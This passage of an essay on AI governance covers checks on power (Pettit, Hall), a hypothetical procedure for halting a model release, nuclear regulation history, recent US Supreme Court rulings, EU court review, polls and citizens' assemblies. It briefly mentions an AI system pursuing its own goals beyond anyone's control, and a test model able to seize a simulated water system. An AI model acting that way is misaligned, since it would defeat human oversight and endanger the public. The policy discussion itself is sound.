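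The regulator's decisions also affect the public, who are less able than developers to challenge them in court. US courts normally hear cases only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or soon will. So a developer can challenge a ban, but a citizen who thinks the regulator has approved something dangerous would struggle to bring a case. If only developers can challenge the regulator, it will mostly face complaints that it is too strict.

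In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argues for giving some decisions to bodies at arm's length from elected politicians, partly because politicians have interests of their own. His test therefore allows unelected experts to make decisions, provided that the people they affect can contest what they do.

### Hall's three requirements

Andy Hall, the political economist who wrote the Free Systems essay on enlightened absolutism, is more concerned with what makes a check on power last. He distinguishes three kinds of dictatorship that AI might bring about. A company might become too powerful for anyone to regulate, a government might use AI to make opposition impossible, or an AI system might pursue its own goals without anyone being able to stop it. He draws three requirements from the history of constitutions:

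- **Divided power.** In the Roman Republic, as the historian Polybius described it, the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each check the others.
- **Self-enforcing limits.** Powerful people must have more to lose by breaking the limits than by keeping them. After 1688 English monarchs needed Parliament's consent for taxes and faced a credible threat of removal, so it paid them to keep the bargain.
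- **Institutions that outlast individuals.** Frederick II's reforms depended on Frederick.

Hall admires the values in Anthropic's constitution for Claude but thinks the document fails all three. It prohibits Claude from helping anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic, but Anthropic could retrain Claude to approve of whatever the company did. He makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's and Google's published principles.

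As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members with a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal discussions. The board could have the power to delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, and employees could trigger a delay by petition. If Anthropic feared falling behind, it could promise to accept such a board once OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same.

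OpenAI's history suggests that self-enforcing limits are hard to create inside a company. In November 2023 its non-profit board used its legal control of the company to dismiss Altman, but could not enforce the decision. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

A public regulator does not automatically meet Hall's requirements either. The table compares a company with two possible regulators.

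| | AI company | Regulator with broad licensing powers | Regulator with narrow powers and outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided power | Executives write, interpret and enforce the company's principles | Officials write, interpret and enforce the standards | Legislators set the limits, officials investigate and judges settle disputes |
| Self-enforcing limits | Breaking a promise may cost it staff, customers and reputation | Officials lose little by delaying an application | An order lapses unless officials can justify it |
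| Outlasting individuals | New owners or managers can rewrite the principles | The law remains, but new officials can change its effect | New officials have to work within the same limits |

A regulator with broad powers looks a lot like Hall's picture of Anthropic, but it answers to different people than a company does. Legislators can question its officials and cut its budget, and a court can order them to follow the law. Voters have no comparable power over a company executive who decides that a small chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Customers can leave, but that doesn't help a bystander who never bought anything from the company.

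Company executives have less reach than a regulator. If Anthropic wrongly refuses to release a safe model, another developer can release a similar one, whereas a regulator's refusal can bind every developer. A company also can't fine its critics. Leaving decisions to executives avoids giving anyone a veto over the whole industry, but it gives outsiders very little control over the risks each company takes.

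The power to veto releases is also much less than Hall's second kind of dictatorship requires. To watch and control its citizens, a government must be able to use powerful AI, and an agency that could only stop releases would not have that ability. Legislators could maintain this limit by barring the agency from using developers' models for anything except testing.

### Six safeguards and their costs

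| Safeguard | How it limits officials | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow statutory definition | They can act only against dangers that legislators have named | A new kind of danger may fall outside it |
| Published reasons | Outsiders can compare cases and notice favouritism | The details may help criminals or rivals |
| Court review | A judge can cancel an unlawful order | Cases take time, and few judges know much about AI |
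| Separate investigators and judges | Nobody rules on a case that he or she built | The system needs more experts, and the judge has to learn the case from the beginning |
| Time limits on emergency orders | An order ends unless officials justify it again | A developer may stall until the order runs out |
| Sunset clause | The power itself ends unless legislators renew it | Opponents can end a useful law by blocking one vote |

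Time limits on a regulator's powers do little if renewal becomes routine. US presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. An AI order that officials could extend by signing the same form again would be permanent in practice.

Sunset clauses work better when legislators know how officials have used the power. The part of the Patriot Act that officials used to justify collecting phone records in bulk had an expiry date, and Congress renewed it several times while the public knew nothing about the programme. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. The next expiry date, in 2015, put pressure on Congress to act, and Congress ended the bulk collection. Without the disclosure, Congress might well have renewed the law again.

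### An order to halt a release

Suppose Congress gives a director of AI safety the power to halt a release, subject to all six safeguards. A developer plans to release a model on 20 March. On 10 March government testers find that it can seize control of a simulated city water system in four attempts out of ten. The order might proceed as follows:

1. **10 March.** The director halts the release. The law lets her do this only if she has evidence that the model could help cause more than 50 deaths, and she has to state that evidence in a short notice.
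2. **12 March.** She gives the developer her full reasons and publishes a summary. Only the developer and the court see how the attack works.
3. **17 March.** A federal judge who had no part in the tests confirms the order or cancels it. If the judge has not ruled by the end of the day, the order lapses.
4. **31 March.** The judge holds a full hearing if the developer still objects, and hears its experts. If the developer repairs the model at any stage, the testers have five days to examine it again.
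5. **9 April.** The order expires, 30 days after it began, unless the director persuades the judge that the danger remains.
6. **Five years after the law takes effect.** The director's power ends unless Congress renews it.

If the developer accepts the finding, repairs the model by 24 March and passes the second test on 29 March, it releases the model nine days late. At a hypothetical $10 million a day, the delay costs $90 million.

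Now suppose the model is safe and the director wants to punish the developer for criticising the president. She can't give that as her reason, so she has to exaggerate a test result. The testers know the real result, and the judge can question them on 17 March. If the judge cancels the order, the developer can still release its model on time.

The weakest point in this procedure is the judge's dependence on experts. The testers work for the director, and the people who know the model best work for the developer. A court could appoint its own adviser, but it would have to find one who understood frontier models and had no ties to either side.

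Congress would also have to decide whether an order lapses or stays in force when a judge misses the deadline. A dangerous model may go on sale before the judge rules if the order lapses, but an official who issued a bad order benefits from every delay if it stays in force. For a model that nobody could recall after release, a single extension of a few days would probably be worth the risk of prolonging a bad order.

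The first five steps don't help if the director ignores a real danger, because the judge then has no order to review. A law could let a state attorney general or an employee of the developer ask the judge to make the director explain why she has not acted. Judges would have to dismiss weak requests quickly to keep companies from using them to delay their rivals.

### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

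A regulator is more likely to ignore a danger if it also has to help the industry grow. In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and making sure the stations were safe. By the early 1970s critics thought the commission was putting growth ahead of safety. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the government's own reactor researchers doubted that the systems would work as promised.

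Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected power stations, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

The split didn't immediately change how the regulators thought, since many of the same people kept doing the work. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude persisted in the new commission. More recent critics have instead complained that an agency responsible only for safety has too little reason to care about the electricity a safe reactor would produce. In 2024 Congress told the commission that its mission should include not unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power.

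The FRONTIER Act would put its AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. The secretary who could stop a dangerous model would also be responsible for the industry's success. A separate agency would avoid that conflict, but it would compete with Commerce for the same few engineers. The history of nuclear regulation suggests that separation is worthwhile but not enough to make a regulator weigh safety against benefits well.

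### Independence and the president

Separating a regulator from the department that promotes its industry does not settle how far the president should control the regulator. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members. Hanson said the president had given no cause. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has since made such dismissals much easier to defend.

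The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission. Under a 1914 law, presidents could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed two Democratic members in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an agency that writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies is using executive power. In his view, the Constitution gives that power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the people who exercise it.

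Roberts argued that voters can hold a president accountable for bad regulation only if the president is in charge of it. He also argued that protecting officials from dismissal does not free them from politics, because it tends to make them more dependent on Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that some decisions, such as those about nuclear energy, should rest on expertise and the public good, not on who is in favour with the people in office.

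If the director in the imagined case served at the president's pleasure, an elected politician could remove her, which answers much of the complaint that nobody chose the experts. But a president who wanted to punish a developer could also dismiss a director who refused to help. The ruling therefore weakens the part of the enlightened dictatorship objection about unelected experts and strengthens the part about abuse, which the administration's dispute with Anthropic had already made more than a theoretical worry.

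Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but shared some of this concern. He wrote that a business that has fallen out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, but a president can now direct several agencies against it. He also pointed out that Congress can give away a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back, because the president is likely to veto the attempt. This weakens the argument that the legislature could always abolish an AI regulator. A sunset clause largely solves the problem, because the power expires without Congress having to pass a bill that the president could veto.

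If the members of a new AI commission had powers similar to Slaughter's, Congress probably couldn't give them the protection from removal that she lost. Congress might cite the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose governors the court treated differently on the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads that ruling as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes it as a narrow decision that the administration had not let a Fed official argue her case. On either reading, the ruling offers little support for protecting an AI regulator, which would have no such history.

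Congress could still change how a commission makes decisions by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Suppose a five-member AI commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to act. Those three could not punish a developer without a vote from the opposition. But if the president dismissed both opposition members, the remaining three could not act at all, even against a dangerous model. The rule would limit an overzealous president, but it would also help one who wanted no regulation and slow down an emergency stop.

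### What American courts can review

Another recent Supreme Court ruling, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), makes narrow definitions more valuable. For the previous forty years, US courts often had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was permissible. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may still learn from an agency's experience.

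Under the ruling, a judge would not have to defer to the imagined director if she claimed that "deaths" included suicides among people who lost their jobs to AI. The ruling would help a developer much less if it disputed the testers' finding that four attempts out of ten had succeeded, because courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy. It would also help less if Congress expressly let the director decide which precautions were adequate. The judge would then ask only whether she had stayed within that authority and reasoned properly.

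The Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024) dealt with an agency that acted as both prosecutor and judge. The commission had accused the investment adviser George Jarkesy of fraud, tried the case before its own officials and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The court held that he was entitled to a jury because the case resembled an ordinary fraud claim and the penalty was meant to punish.

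The right to a jury has limits. In June 2026 the court ruled eight to one that the Federal Communications Commission could issue penalty orders against telephone companies without a jury. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* explains that the orders were not binding and that the companies could have a jury trial before they had to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the decision a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*.

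An AI regulator that wanted to fine a developer for lying about its safety tests would probably have to offer the developer a jury trial at some stage, since lying about tests is close to fraud. It is harder to predict whether a fine for a late incident report would require one, because late reporting looks less like anything in the old common law. An order to halt a release differs from both because it prevents harm instead of punishing with a fine. *Jarkesy* would therefore do little to restrain the power to halt releases, which is the power that worries critics most.

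### How EU courts review the Commission

The European Union's treaties require the European Commission to be completely independent and forbid its members to take instructions from any government. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it can't remove the official who handles a particular AI case. Parliament has never passed such a motion, though the Commission led by Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 when one looked likely to pass.

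The courts are the main check on the Commission's individual decisions. A company has about two months to challenge a decision at the EU's General Court, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under the AI Act, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a model provider. They give the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate and supports its conclusion.

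EU courts have overruled the European Commission, sometimes many years later. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominant position. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in October 2024, fifteen years after the Commission's decision.

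Intel could recover its fine. A developer whose model the Commission had ordered off the market would need a much quicker ruling, because suing doesn't suspend the order. The developer would have to ask the court to suspend it temporarily and show that waiting would cause serious and irreparable damage. European judges can therefore correct an unjust fine better than an unjust order to withdraw a model, unless they are willing to suspend the order within days.

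### What polls can show about legitimacy

Judges can decide whether officials have obeyed a law, but not whether the public wanted it. American polls in October 2026 found wide support for more AI regulation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia whether the US government should do more to regulate AI or companies should regulate themselves. Nearly seven in ten chose more government regulation, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats. The margin of error was 3.1 percentage points.

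National surveys had similar results. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, reported that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

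People seem more worried about present dangers than about the most extreme ones. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes a poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A regulator that concentrated on extinction might therefore have less public support than the figures for regulation in general suggest.

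The polls are good evidence against the claim that a small elite is forcing regulation on an unwilling public, but much weaker evidence of support for a central regulator. The Georgia question offered a choice between the government and the companies, so a voter who would rather rely on lawsuits or compulsory insurance had no obvious answer. In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested support for a regulator more directly. It showed about 3,600 registered voters arguments for and against several proposals, and roughly three-quarters then supported a new federal agency for AI.

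Trust is a harder problem for supporters of a public regulator. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that distrust of big technology companies crosses party lines. But respondents to a Navigator Research survey most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. Many Americans apparently want experts whom neither the president nor the companies control, which is difficult to arrange inside the federal government after *Slaughter*. Licensed private verifiers fit that description better, although developers would pay them.

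Even overwhelming public support would not be enough for a regulator to pass Pettit's test, because voters may approve of an agency that nobody could challenge if it changed, just as a kind master's slaves may be content. Opinion can also shift quickly, and these polls followed months of news about AI agents breaking into computer systems. Polls show what people want officials to do, but in Estlund's account the right to do it comes from a fair procedure, such as an elected legislature's vote.

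### Citizens' assemblies

Unlike most polls, a citizens' assembly gives people time to study a question before they answer it. Its members are chosen largely by lot, hear evidence and witnesses, and make recommendations. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, of 18 people each, spent five days considering when an AI system should have to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. Most jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. People without technical training could make the kind of value judgement that Dahl thought experts had no special authority to make.

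The campaign group Connected by Data brought together eleven members of the public as a People's Panel on AI during the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. After hearing from experts that week, the panel called for a global governing body for AI that would include citizens as well as governments, companies and academics. But the governments at the summit had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to respond to it.

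Such groups are too small to measure national opinion precisely, and whoever organises them can influence the result by choosing the witnesses and framing the questions. They also have no authority over people who didn't take part. Ireland dealt with this lack of authority in its debate on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. An assembly on AI could recommend how much catastrophic risk a regulator should accept, but elected legislators would have to vote on the limit.
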